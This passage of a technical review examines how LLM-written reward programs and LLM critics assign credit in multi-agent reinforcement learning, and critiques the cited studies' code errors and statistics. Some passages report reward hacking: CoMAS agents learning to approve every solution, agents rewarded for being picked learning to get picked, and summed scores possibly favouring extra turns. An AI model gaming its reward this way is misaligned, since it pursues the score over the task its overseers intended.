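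A small network $f$ then learns to turn the factors $z_t$ at each step into a reward. Training minimises

$$\Bigl(R - \sum_t f(z_t)\Bigr)^2$$

over recorded episodes, so that the predicted rewards add up to the reward $R$ that actually came at the end. In team games the network predicts a separate reward for each agent.

The factors help by leaving out irrelevant variables. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find a hidden door button in a room with a light switch, which is easier to reach. The light is on in most of the early successes, so a network that sees every variable learns to reward switching it on. The network can't make this mistake if the language model has left the light out of the factors. In the landmark game with six agents, the average correlation with the true reward at each step was 0.02 for the 26 raw numbers in an observation and 0.50 for the factors.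 In a predator–prey game the improvement was smaller, from 0.01 to 0.12.

Before training, the language model writes five versions of the function and merges them into one. The program runs the merged function on randomly collected situations and returns any error message to the model until the code works. Without this step, none of the functions for the landmark game ran.

A language model's code can run without errors and still be wrong. The longer version of *Latent Reward* (2024) includes a function for a simulated humanoid that has to stand up. One factor is meant to measure how close the torso is to its ideal orientation, but the code computes it as 1 minus the sum of the absolute values of four orientation numbers, whose squares always add up to 1. A torso turned by half a revolution about any of its three axes therefore gets the same top score as the ideal pose. In LaRe such an error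 does limited damage because the network can learn to give little weight to a factor that doesn't help predict the final reward, but the network can't make up for a factor that the language model left out.

Qu and colleagues tested LaRe in the landmark and predator–prey games with 6, 15 and 30 agents, and it outperformed every other method for redistributing the final reward. It also did about as well as independent PPO trained on the true individual rewards at every step, a demanding comparison that has not yet been made for LCA. They also tried averaging the predicted rewards over the agents at each step, a control missing from the work on LLM-MCA. Performance dropped markedly, so a good part of the gain came from dividing the credit among the agents.

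Qu and colleagues modified these games so that every agent has its own reward at each step and the final reward is the total, as in the ten-agent sum. This favours dividing the final reward among agents and steps, because there is a true division for the network to recover. Many team tasks lack one.

### Fixing the whole rule in advance

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, leave nothing in the credit rule to be learned. Their method replaces QMIX's mixing network with a program that computes

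$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(\tau_i, u_i) + b(s).$$

The language model writes the weights $w_i$ and the term $b$ as fixed functions of the situation $s$. Each agent's network still learns its own $Q_i$ from the team reward. When $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is wrong, the correction that reaches agent $i$ is proportional to $w_i$, so an agent with weight 0.6 gets three times the correction of an agent with weight 0.2.

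The team reward remains the target, so a bad rule here doesn't give the agents a new goal, as a bad individual reward can. The rule can still slow learning or make good values impossible to represent. In any one situation the formula is a sum of one term per agent, so, like VDN, it can't represent the two-branch game. Li and colleagues justify the sum with an approximation that holds only near the team's best joint action.

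The prompt describes the game, the team reward and the meaning of each number in the state. For StarCraft, it also includes tactical advice from the researchers, such as how far ranged units should stay from their enemies. One language model writes three candidate functions. The system runs each of them once and sends any errors back to the model. A second language model then picks the best candidate based on the code, and the cycle repeats three times. The system gives neither model information about how agents perform with the function.

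Li and colleagues report that QLLM outperformed seven conventional methods in foraging, football, particle games and StarCraft, and that it kept performing well with 15 and 25 agents in the landmark game, where the conventional methods deteriorated. They give the scores only as curves. The StarCraft runs took 5.38 hours on average, against 9.05 for QMIX, because QLLM has no mixing network to train. One round of writing the credit function took about 15 minutes. The extra candidates and rounds mattered in StarCraft, where a function written in a single attempt was only slightly better than QMIX.

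The function that Li and colleagues print for a football game contains a mistake that passed both checks. In the prompt, three numbers encode possession. The first is 1 if nobody has the ball, the second is 1 if the agents' team has it, and the third is 1 if the opponents have it. The code treats the first number as the one for the agents' team, so it uses its attacking weights when the ball is loose and its defending weights when the team has the ball. It also looks up the ball carrier in columns that the prompt describes as invalid.

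The intended rule would give a player carrying the ball at a distance of 0.3 from the goal over 99% of the weight, whereas the printed rule can't give any player more than 48% while the team has the ball. QLLM still did well in football, perhaps because the weights are always positive, which satisfies QMIX's condition, and the agents' networks can adapt to odd weights. The mistake may even have helped, since the intended rule would have left the other players with almost nothing to learn from. QLLM's success in football is therefore poor evidence that the rule assigns credit as Li and colleagues describe.

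### Measuring who gets the credit

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) test what a reward program encourages before relying on it. Their main example is Overcooked, a game in which two chefs make soup together. In one kitchen, a counter separates the chefs, so one must pass ingredients and dishes across to the other, who cooks. Only a soup with three onions earns the team reward of 20.

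The game comes with bonuses written by people, which give a chef 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish at a useful time and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. The supplier gets nothing for passing an onion, and the cook gets 5 even for a soup that nobody ordered. Chefs trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

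Urgun and Gungor have OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol revise the rule, which it writes as a program with up to twelve named terms. The terms use numeric features such as positions, held objects and the contents of the pots. Automatic checks confirm that the program has the right format, gives the same answer each time and returns finite numbers of a reasonable size. A diagnostic module then replays recorded situations twice, once with a chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and compares the rewards the program gives. For foraging, a different module measures how much credit goes to successful joint pickups, idling and movement towards food that both agents can reach. Urgun and Gungor design these diagnostics by hand for each task.

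The language model receives the measurements, the game's source code and the records of earlier training runs. In the divided kitchen, its first revision penalised invalid soups, and the chefs then delivered nothing. When the program also credited both chefs for useful ingredients in the pot, the return rose to 110.7. A later version that also credited the supplier when the cook collected a valid soup reached 128.7. Each figure comes from a single development run. On five new runs, the final program averaged 87.2, as the table shows.

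| Source of the reward | Overcooked, divided kitchen | Overcooked, separate kitchens | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Written by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Language model with training statistics | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Language-model agent without diagnostics | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Language-model agent with diagnostics | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The agent with diagnostics came first in all three tasks, but the margins are uncertain. In the divided kitchen, it beat the handwritten reward by 21.6, with a 95% interval from −8.8 to 50.3. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so a lucky search could explain some of the differences between the language-model methods.

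The evidence about the division of credit is much stronger. For each useful ingredient in the pot, the final program gives 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. Urgun and Gungor changed this split to 6 and 0 without changing the team's total. The return fell from 68.1 to 0.4, and useful ingredients in the pot from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, because the supplier stopped supplying. The handwritten reward shows the same effect. It splits the game's own bonuses equally between the chefs, which was enough to raise the return from 0.4 to 65.6.

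Sharing credit equally helped the team in Overcooked but hurt LaRe's agents, because the tasks require different amounts of cooperation. An agent can reach a landmark alone, but it takes two chefs to get an onion into the pot. A rule that credits only the agent that completes an action therefore works for reaching landmarks but fails in Overcooked.

### Rewards for subgoals

A language model can also give each agent a subgoal and reward it for reaching that subgoal. *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment with Pretrained Language Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SAMA. SAMA gives the model a task manual and a description of the current situation in words. The model chooses the team's next goal, divides it into one subgoal per agent, and writes code that returns 1 when an agent has reached its subgoal and 0 otherwise. SAMA prepares subgoals for many possible situations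 beforehand to avoid calling the model throughout training.

In an earlier version, *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), SAMA came close to or beat the best existing methods in Overcooked with a tenth to a fifth of the training samples. However, if an agent misses its subgoal, the language model may revise the plan up to three times. The game is reset to the earlier situation each time, and the reported results leave out these failed trials. Even after training, SAMA needs the language model to set subgoals while the team plays.

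### Why free text is harder

A written rule takes almost no compute to run, even over millions of steps, though finding a good one can take a lot. Urgun and Gungor allowed each search as much training as six full runs. The rule gives the same rollout the same credit every time, so it avoids the shifting scale of a critic that writes numbers directly. People can also test it on invented situations. One example with the agents' team in possession would have revealed the football mistake before any training.

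The drawback is that a mistake in the rule recurs in every rollout until it is corrected. A critic that read the Overcooked games might detect that the chefs were serving one-onion soups, but a fixed bonus rewards each one. The rule can also use only the variables that its program receives. These may be enough in a game with numeric states, because each variable keeps its meaning. In the football state, for example, the 89th number is always the ball's horizontal position.

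Teams of language models have few such variables. The record of a conversation has no column showing that the planner misunderstood the question or that the analyst ignored a warning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that credit in these teams also has to pass through roles, messages and decisions to create new agents, which have no clear counterpart in games. Zhang adds that intermediate steps can rarely be checked. For example, whether a web search was a good idea depends on what it finds. A program can easily test whether a database query ran, but not whether it answered the right question.

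Programs can judge some kinds of text quite well. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had a language model write programs that grade how relevant documents are to a search query. On three collections, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as a language-model judge did. For a query about when the Salvation Army was founded, one program looks for a sentence about the founding that contains the year 1865 or 1878. This works because the language model could specify what to look for when it wrote the program. It would be much harder to list in advance the ways one agent's message could mislead another.

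Each query also needed its own programs, which cost $0.17 to $0.49. That is cheap if the programs grade a large pool of documents. But if a team of language models attempts each training question only a few times, writing a new program for every question could cost more than judging the attempts directly.

General-purpose programs avoid that problem but are less accurate. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) used small committees of programs to choose the better of two answers. The committees were right 78.1% of the time, against 85.7% for the best language-model judge, so they made about 50% more errors. They were also about 47 times as fast as a mid-sized language model with similar accuracy. Huang and colleagues therefore let the programs decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. With one small model, this was more accurate than using that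 model for every case, and 2.9 times as fast. A text-based team could similarly use programs to check whether queries run and a critic to read the messages.

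## How does a critic train a team of language models?

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) use a large language model to score every action taken by a team of smaller models, and train each agent on its own scores. They call the critic a "coach" and the method MAPPA, short for multiagent systems with per-action process rewards from AI feedback. A process reward depends on how well an agent works at each step, not only on the final result.

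### One training step

The simpler of MAPPA's two teams solves competition mathematics problems with three agents that work in sequence. The Problem Solver drafts a solution. The Code Executor reads the draft and can write and run Python programs to check it, over up to five turns. The final agent reads the Code Executor's output and gives the team's answer. All three start as copies of the same small model, but each has its own weights, so training one agent can't overwrite what another has learned.

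In each training step, the team attempts 32 problems. For every action, the critic receives the problem, a description of the three roles, what the agent read and wrote, and the output of any program it ran. For the final agent, the critic also receives the correct answer. It doesn't receive what later agents did, so a draft that seems helpful earns a high score even if it turns out not to help. Li and colleagues suggest tracing outcomes backwards through the team instead, but they haven't tested this.

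The critic replies with a score from 0 to 10 and can add comments. Li and colleagues found that this scale worked better than decimals between 0 and 1, probably because marks out of ten are more common in the text that language models learn from. In one of their examples, a Problem Solver had to count rectangles in a twelve-sided polygon. It made a wrong assumption, tested it against the example in the question, dropped it, and then got stuck. The critic gave it 0.8 (their examples show scores on the 0-to-1 scale) because it had reasoned carefully and corrected itself. A reward for correct answers would have given this draft nothing unless a later agent had solved the problem.

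Only the number reaches the agent's training. (Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), in *LangMARL*, use the critic's words instead, to rewrite each agent's prompt without training any weights.) The program divides the score by ten to get $c_t$ and subtracts a penalty:

$$r_t = c_t - 0.01\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is zero at first and grows as the agent changes, which discourages the agent from producing strange text that happens to score well.

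Next, the program adds up the rewards for this action and for all later actions by the same agent in the rollout. The advantage compares this sum with the other sums in the batch:

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Bigl(\sum_{k \ge t} r_k - \mu\Bigr),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all agents and all rollouts. Each agent's weights then change according to the advantages of its own actions, with PPO's limit on the size of an update.

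The team produces new rollouts with the new weights, and the cycle starts again. Fresh rollouts can matter a lot. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), agents learn from a language model's preferences between pairs of outputs. One version scored 7.5% on a test of calling software functions with pairs collected before training, and 14.8% with the same number of pairs collected in four rounds during training.

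Suppose MAPPA's critic gives the Problem Solver's draft 8, each of the Code Executor's three turns 6, and the final answer 7. Without the penalty, the sums are 0.8 for the draft, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 for the Code Executor's turns, and 0.7 for the answer. Their mean is 1.02. If this were the whole batch, the draft would have a negative advantage despite having the highest score, because the Problem Solver acts only once.

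The Problem Solver can still learn over many rollouts, because good drafts are penalised less than bad ones, but the shared mean adds noise. Zhang describes a remedy from another method, Dr. MAS, which normalises each agent's advantages using that agent's own statistics. Training with Dr. MAS was stable on mathematics tasks where the usual multi-agent form of GRPO diverged.

Adding up the scores also favours agents that take more turns, since no score is negative. A Code Executor that takes three turns scored 6 earns 0.6 for each, or 1.8 in total, twice the 0.9 it would earn by finishing in one turn scored 9. In training with the larger of two models, the share of the Code Executor's actions that successfully ran a program rose sharply. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to use its tools better. That may be right, but adding up the scores may also have encouraged it to take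 more turns.

### Whose attempts are comparable?

MAPPA updates its agents with REINFORCE++. Li and colleagues rejected GRPO because it compares attempts at the same prompt, and only the Problem Solver gets the same prompt each time. The Code Executor's prompt also includes the Problem Solver's draft, which varies between attempts. An attempt that starts from a confused draft may score lower than one that starts from a sound draft, even if the Code Executor did better work. Sampling several Code Executor responses to one fixed draft would make the prompts identical, but it would require separate rollouts for each agent and prevent the agents from adapting to each other.

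However, REINFORCE++ makes an even looser comparison than GRPO, because the actions in a batch come from different problems and roles, while GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. A more practical reason to avoid GRPO here is that Li and colleagues' settings allow only two attempts per problem. With two attempts, GRPO's normalisation produces advantages of opposite sign and equal size, and that size is the same whether the scores differ by one point or by nine.

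*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) avoids the problem with less computation. At each turn of a team discussion, the agent writes several candidate messages, and the program scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion. The candidates are fully comparable because they respond to the same conversation, and the team still produces only one complete discussion. The method also rewards parts of a message separately, because one message may contain a useful fact, a repetition and a question.

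### The missing file

MAPPA's second team works on DSBench, a set of prediction tasks in the style of online data-science competitions. A Data Engineer cleans the data and saves it in several files. A Modeler uses the training files to fit a statistical model and saves the model. An Analyst loads the model and the processed test data, and writes the predictions to a final file.

If the Data Engineer fails to save the test data, the Analyst's program crashes with a file-not-found error, the team delivers nothing, and a shared reward would penalise all three agents equally. In MAPPA, the critic that scores the Analyst receives the error message and a list of the files that earlier agents saved. It is instructed to blame the Data Engineer if the test data are missing from the list, the Modeler if the model is missing, and the Analyst's own code if both files are there. The critic scores the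 Data Engineer's actions separately and can detect that they left out a required file.

This part of the job hardly needs a language model, because a short program could look up the missing file just as well. The critic is more useful for mistakes that cause no crash or missing file. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a Data Engineer listed the columns to process before creating two new ones, so the new columns silently disappeared from the data. The critic found the error and gave the action a score of 0.6.

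Li and colleagues' scoring rubric gives 2 or 3 points to an agent whose code crashed because of an upstream failure, and 4 or 5 to an agent whose own code had errors. This doesn't quite match their statement that the critic gives a low score to the agent that caused a missing file and doesn't penalise the one that ran into it. Before training, the Analyst averaged 5.6, so a crash it didn't cause would put it about three points below that. The lower score may be defensible because the Analyst could have avoided the crash: it receives a list of the available files and an instruction to report any that are missing. But it's hard to see why ignoring the list should score lower than writing faulty code.

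The rubric also caps the Analyst's score based on the quality of the predictions. In tasks that sort cases into two classes, the Analyst can get at most 3 points if the predictions are barely better than guessing. Because the Modeler chose and trained the model, this cap can apply even if the Analyst used the model perfectly, which makes the Analyst's individual reward partly a team reward.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the rubric. A language model reads a finished rollout and marks which conditions for success each step established, broke or repaired. A fixed formula then turns these marks into credit. It gives less weight to conditions that depend on a broken one, keeps unrelated conditions at full weight, and credits each step with the change in the total.

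In the pipeline, the conditions might be saved training data, saved test data, a trained model and finished predictions. If the test data were missing, the Modeler would still earn a quarter of the total for its model, which needs only the training data. An Analyst that couldn't proceed would earn zero instead of a penalty. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on single agents. On text-based household tasks, it raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps.

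### Twelve successes become sixteen

Li and colleagues trained the mathematics team on 512 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. They tested the team on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME and 32 from the easier American Mathematics Competition (AMC), with four attempts at each problem. The critic was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents were copies of either Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, or a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

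| Test | Agents | Before training | Best checkpoint | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% | 120 |
| AMC | Qwen3-4B | 78.1% | 85.9% | 128 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.5B model | 24.2% | 29.2% | 120 |
| AMC | 1.5B model | 60.9% | 78.1% | 128 |
| AIME 2025, limited information | Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 43.3% | 120 |
| AMC, limited information | Qwen3-4B | 72.7% | 76.6% | 128 |
| Data-science pipeline | Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 66.7% | 24 |

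In the tests with limited information, each agent after the Problem Solver saw only the previous agent's output and not the original problem.

Every result comes from a single training run, and the table shows the best checkpoint (a saved state of the agents during training) for each test. This matters most for the smaller gains. Li and colleagues tested the mathematics team every four steps of a 106-step run, or about 26 times. On AIME, the larger model gained 21 correct answers in 120 attempts, which is too many to explain by the choice of checkpoint. The smaller model gained only six, which picking the best of 26 results could produce without any learning.

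The evidence from the pipeline is weaker. The team's successes rose from 12 to 16 out of 24 attempts, on only six test tasks. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the team would succeed at least 16 times in about one evaluation in 13, and Li and colleagues evaluated about 42 checkpoints. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes such swings rarer, but four extra successes are still weak evidence of improvement. By the end of training, successes had fallen back to 14. All the lost successes were in classification tasks, perhaps because the critic scored regression tasks more generously.

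Li and colleagues also report that quality improved by up to 47%. This is the relative fall in average error on regression tasks, from 23.2% to 12.3%, counting each failed attempt as a 50% error. Almost all of the improvement comes from two more successes in eight attempts, because the error among successful attempts barely changed, from 7.1% to 6.9%. Quality may really have improved in classification, where accuracy among successful attempts rose from 0.69 to 0.89, but these averages cover only seven and nine attempts, possibly on different tasks.

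### Does it need fewer rollouts?

Li and colleagues argue that MAPPA needs far fewer rollouts than training on outcomes, because each rollout yields a score for every action instead of one result. This is plausible for long tasks that agents usually fail. If every attempt fails, a reward for success is the same for a nearly finished pipeline as for one that crashed in the first line, while a critic can give the nearly finished one a higher score.

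But they never trained the same team on a shared outcome reward, so they haven't measured how many rollouts the critic saves. Producing more scores doesn't by itself mean that the critic saves any, because an outcome reward also updates every action in the rollout. The critic's scores are an improvement only if they track each action's real contribution more closely than the outcome does.

The experiments also don't test a critic on tasks that the agents almost always fail or almost always complete, where it should help most. A reward for success gives an agent the most information when success and failure are equally common. Before training, Qwen3-4B already solved about half of the AIME problems and completed half of the pipeline tasks.

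Some of the mathematics team's gain may have little to do with credit assignment. Each agent could write at most about 4,000 tokens, including its private reasoning, and any text beyond that was lost. With Qwen3-4B, all three agents' responses became shorter during training, so the limit probably cut off fewer answers. The critic's prompt mentions the limit, but a reward for correct answers would also teach agents to finish within it.

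The experiments also don't test the claim that MAPPA works without known answers, because every experiment used known answers to score the final agent. That agent's training was therefore partly outcome-based. Comparing MAPPA with a team in which only the final agent learns, from correct answers alone, would be informative and take little compute.

The critic also takes time and money. Li and colleagues report 3 to 9 critic calls per rollout and 3,000 to 10,000 per run, at a cost of $50 to $150 per run. A mathematics run took 8 to 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the main bottleneck was waiting for the critic, which took 2 to 5 seconds per call. The reported total number of calls looks too low, because 106 steps with 32 problems per step and at least three calls per rollout would need at least 10,176 calls, and twice as many with two attempts per problem. Even so, $150 is little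 for a training run of this kind. The delay is the bigger drawback, and any time saved by needing fewer rollouts would have to make up for it.

*MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It trains teams that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. In one team, a Leader divides the question among several Searchers and passes their reports to an Answerer. This team learned from a mixture of the team reward and a language model's scores for the Searchers' reports, and its average score over seven question sets rose from 28.6% to 34.6%. A simpler team, with one Searcher and one Answerer, learned mainly from whether the answer was correct, and its average rose from 25.1% to 36.1%.

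The gain with the critic was only about half as large, but the two gains aren't directly comparable because the teams have different structures and the simpler one had more room to improve. The critic-trained team scored slightly higher on questions that require combining several facts, where a Leader should help most, but about 5 points lower on simple questions.

Sun and colleagues got the best result, 38.7%, by replacing the critic with a teacher. They froze the trained version of the simpler team and used it to evaluate every token that the Searchers wrote. The advantage of token $a_t$ after the text $h_t$ is

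$$0.01 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

which is positive if the teacher would have been more likely to write that token than the Searcher was. This gives feedback on each search decision, whereas a critic's score covers a whole report. It also works when every attempt fails. But Sun and colleagues point out that it measures the teacher's preferences, not how much a token contributed to the answer. Training the teacher also requires questions with known answers, so the method isn't an option where a critic is most needed.

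### Learning from debate

In other teams, the models have equal roles and discuss the same question. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) train language models to debate. Each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers, and revises its own over several turns. A separate model, trained on questions with known answers, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. Park and colleagues call this model a verifier, but its estimates can be wrong.

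An agent's reward for an answer also depends on what follows. For agent $a$ at turn $t$ it is, on average,

$$R_{t,a} = \frac{V_{t,a} + \sum_{t' > t} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \bar{V}_{t'}}{\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t}},$$

where $V_{t,a}$ is the score of the agent's own answer and $\bar{V}_{t'}$ is the average score of all the agents' answers at a later turn. For example, suppose an agent's first answer scores 0.2, the averages in the next two turns are 0.7 and 0.9, and $\gamma$ is 1. The agent's reward is 0.6, so it can earn a lot from a wrong answer that was followed by better ones.

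This only partly solves credit assignment, because the later scores are the same for everyone. A teammate whose first answer scored 0.8 would receive 0.8, and the difference of 0.2 would be the same no matter whose argument changed the others' minds. Park and colleagues therefore added bonuses for agents that correct themselves or precede a change in the majority's answer, but these brought only modest gains.

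The training itself did improve the debates. When three untrained copies of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, debated school mathematics problems, their accuracy fell from 67.7% in the first turn to 64.0% in the third. Copies trained with MAPoRL on a different task, judging whether one statement follows from another, improved from 67.7% to 72.0%. Agents trained on mathematics also did better in debates about that other task. The trained models did no better than before when they answered alone, so they had evidently learned to use each other's answers better. When Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to imitate 1,280 of the best debates between untrained agents, its accuracy in the third turn fell by 11 percentage points.

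*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains agents with scores they give one another, without known answers or a separate critic. For each question, one agent proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes in it, and another gives the solution a score $\tau$ from 1 (fatal mistakes) to 3 (correct). *CoMAS* assigns these jobs at random, so every agent learns all three. The agent that proposed the solution gets a reward of $(\tau - 1)/2$, and the agent that looked for mistakes gets $(3 - \tau)/2$. The scorer gets no reward, only a penalty if its score is unreadable.

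The rewards for solution and evaluation always add up to 1, so an agent can't gain by praising a teammate's work. Each pair of rewards therefore averages exactly 0.5 whatever the agents do. Xue and colleagues take average rewards staying near 0.5 as a sign of stable training, but this is weak evidence.

Xue and colleagues trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared CoMAS with a version of MAPoRL that used known answers. In debates, CoMAS raised the average over seven benchmarks by 1.8 percentage points and MAPoRL by 1.4. In AutoGen, a framework where agents converse in assigned roles, CoMAS raised it by 9.8 points and MAPoRL by 1.4. The AutoGen team had started from a very low level, however. Its score on school mathematics rose from 52.6% to 72.4% with CoMAS, but one untrained copy working alone scored 84.0%.

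The conflict between solver and evaluator was essential. When Xue and colleagues removed the evaluations and had agents score solutions directly, the agents gave lower and lower scores and eventually performed worse than untrained agents. In another test, they removed the scorer. A solution's reward was then the share of evaluators who supported it, and evaluators earned more for agreeing with each other. The agents learned to approve every solution, and their rewards climbed towards the maximum of 1 while their accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

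## Do judged contributions teach a team better than shared or measured ones?

A fair comparison of credit signals changes only the reward and keeps the agents, tasks and update rule the same. Few experiments do this. Theory can answer part of the question because it shows which changes to the reward are safe even if they are inaccurate.

### What can safely be subtracted

Suppose agent $i$ sees $o$ and chooses action $a$. On average, a baseline $b$ changes the update by

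$$\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid o)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a \mid o) = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_i(a \mid o) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid o) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. It also moves $b$ outside the sum, which is only allowed if $b$ is the same for every action. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong prove a more general version, in which the baseline may depend on what teammates did as long as the agent's own action doesn't affect the baseline's average value. This condition holds when teammates work in parallel, but not when a teammate reads the agent's message, because a different message could have led to a different reply.

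A critic's score $c(o,a)$ depends on the action, so it has to stay inside the sum. An agent that learns from this score alone follows

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid o)\, c(o,a)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a \mid o) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid o)\, c(o,a),$$

which increases the expected score from the critic, not the expected team reward. The two directions are the same if the critic's score for each action equals the average team reward after that action, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the action. Otherwise they can be opposite. For example, suppose a planner can write a detailed plan, which leads to success 50% of the time, or a short plan, which succeeds 60% of the time. The critic prefers detail and gives the plans 0.8 and 0.6. If $p$ is the probability of the detailed plan on a logistic scale, the team reward pushes its parameter by $-0.1\,p(1-p)$ on average and the critic's score pushes it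 by $+0.2\,p(1-p)$. More rollouts only make the planner more likely to choose the worse plan. If the planner learned from the team reward plus $\lambda$ times the critic's score, it would still go the wrong way for any $\lambda$ above ½.

Critics may still teach a team better when rollouts are scarce, because their scores may vary much less than the team reward, and a slightly wrong direction can be better than a correct but very noisy one. But a critic has to be accurate about the differences between actions. Ben-Gal and Tong show that a baseline can predict the team reward badly without changing the average update, as long as it ignores the agent's own output. A language model could therefore predict the team's score from everything except the agent's message, and the program could subtract this prediction from the real score. Mistakes in the prediction would add noise without changing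 the goal. LLM-MCA and MAPPA instead have the critic judge the action itself.

### Rewarding only the winner

Ben-Gal and Tong study teams in which several agents answer the same question and a router picks one answer to use. They prove that rewarding only the agent whose answer was picked is a biased measure of each agent's contribution. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's answer 20% of the time. If both answers are correct, removing agent 1 would change nothing, so its contribution is 0, but it receives 0.8 on average. If only agent 2 is correct, removing agent 1 would raise the team's average score from 0.2 to 1, so agent 1's contribution is −0.8, but it receives 0. In both cases, agent 1 receives 0.8 more than it contributes, the same amount that agent 2 loses because agent 1 is there. Agents trained this way learn to get picked, which may not help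 the team. The bias disappears if an agent's answer has no influence on the router's choice.

Contribution signals that subtract a valid baseline have the same average update as the shared reward, so they can only help by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong divide the variance of the update into three parts:

$$\text{variance} = \text{floor} + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\|g\|^2 (\beta - b^*)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\|g\|^2 \zeta^2\bigr].$$

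Here $g$ is the agent's gradient term, $\beta$ is the baseline in use, $b^*$ is the best possible baseline, and $\zeta$ is random error in the signal. A contribution signal with a good baseline can still be worse than the shared reward if estimating the signal introduces too much error.

In one experiment, three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics problems. The exact removal contribution, which requires grading every agent's answer, had 0.26 times the noise of the shared reward early in training and 0.48 times after training. An estimate that used only the grade of the picked answer had 1.9 times the noise of the shared reward early on and 15.4 times after training. It was noisy because it divides by the router's probability of picking an answer, and these probabilities become tiny once the router is confident. Another signal, which avoids this division,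 had 0.66 times the noise of the shared reward early on and 0.80 times after training. Yet over seven runs, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with this signal and by 4.6 with the shared reward.

Ben-Gal and Tong then tested larger teams, where the shared reward is noisier. Each team had nine agents. Six of them learned, with three identical copies in each of two roles. The copies in a role learned from different signals. The router picked answers at random, which removed the bias caused by rewarding only the picked agent and prevented problems with the division. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

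| Learning rate | Shared reward | Picked agent only | Removal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The copy trained on its removal contribution beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons ($p = 0.000075$). It was also more stable at the highest learning rate in the table, where four of the ten copies trained on the shared reward ended more than 5 points below the untrained model and none of the copies trained on removal contributions did. The advantage over rewarding only the picked agent was less clear, with 21 wins in 30 ($p = 0.071$).

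This is good evidence that removing teammates' noise speeds up learning in a large team. But the agents never read each other's work, so the experiment doesn't test whether the signal can identify a helpful message. The result may also depend on the optimiser. When Ben-Gal and Tong normalised the signals as GRPO does, the signal that had been less noisy than the shared reward became 1.92 times as noisy.

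### Answering without the Thinker

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, test removal in a team where one agent does read the other's work. A Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem, and a Solver reads the reasoning and gives the final answer. In their method CCPO, the Solver also answers each problem without the Thinker's help. A verifier compares both answers with the known one, and the Thinker's contribution is

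$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the Thinker gets 1 for turning a wrong answer into a correct one, 0 for making no difference and −1 for making the Solver get wrong a problem it would have got right. The program standardises $\Delta$ using running averages, squeezes it between −1 and 1, and normalises it over the attempts at the same problem.

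Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so its reward is a mixture,

$$r_{\text{Solver}} = g\, z_{\text{joint}} + (1-g)\, z_{\text{solo}},$$

where the $z$ terms are the standardised scores with and without the Thinker. The weight $g$ is ½ if the Thinker has made no difference on average, and it rises as the Thinker becomes more helpful.

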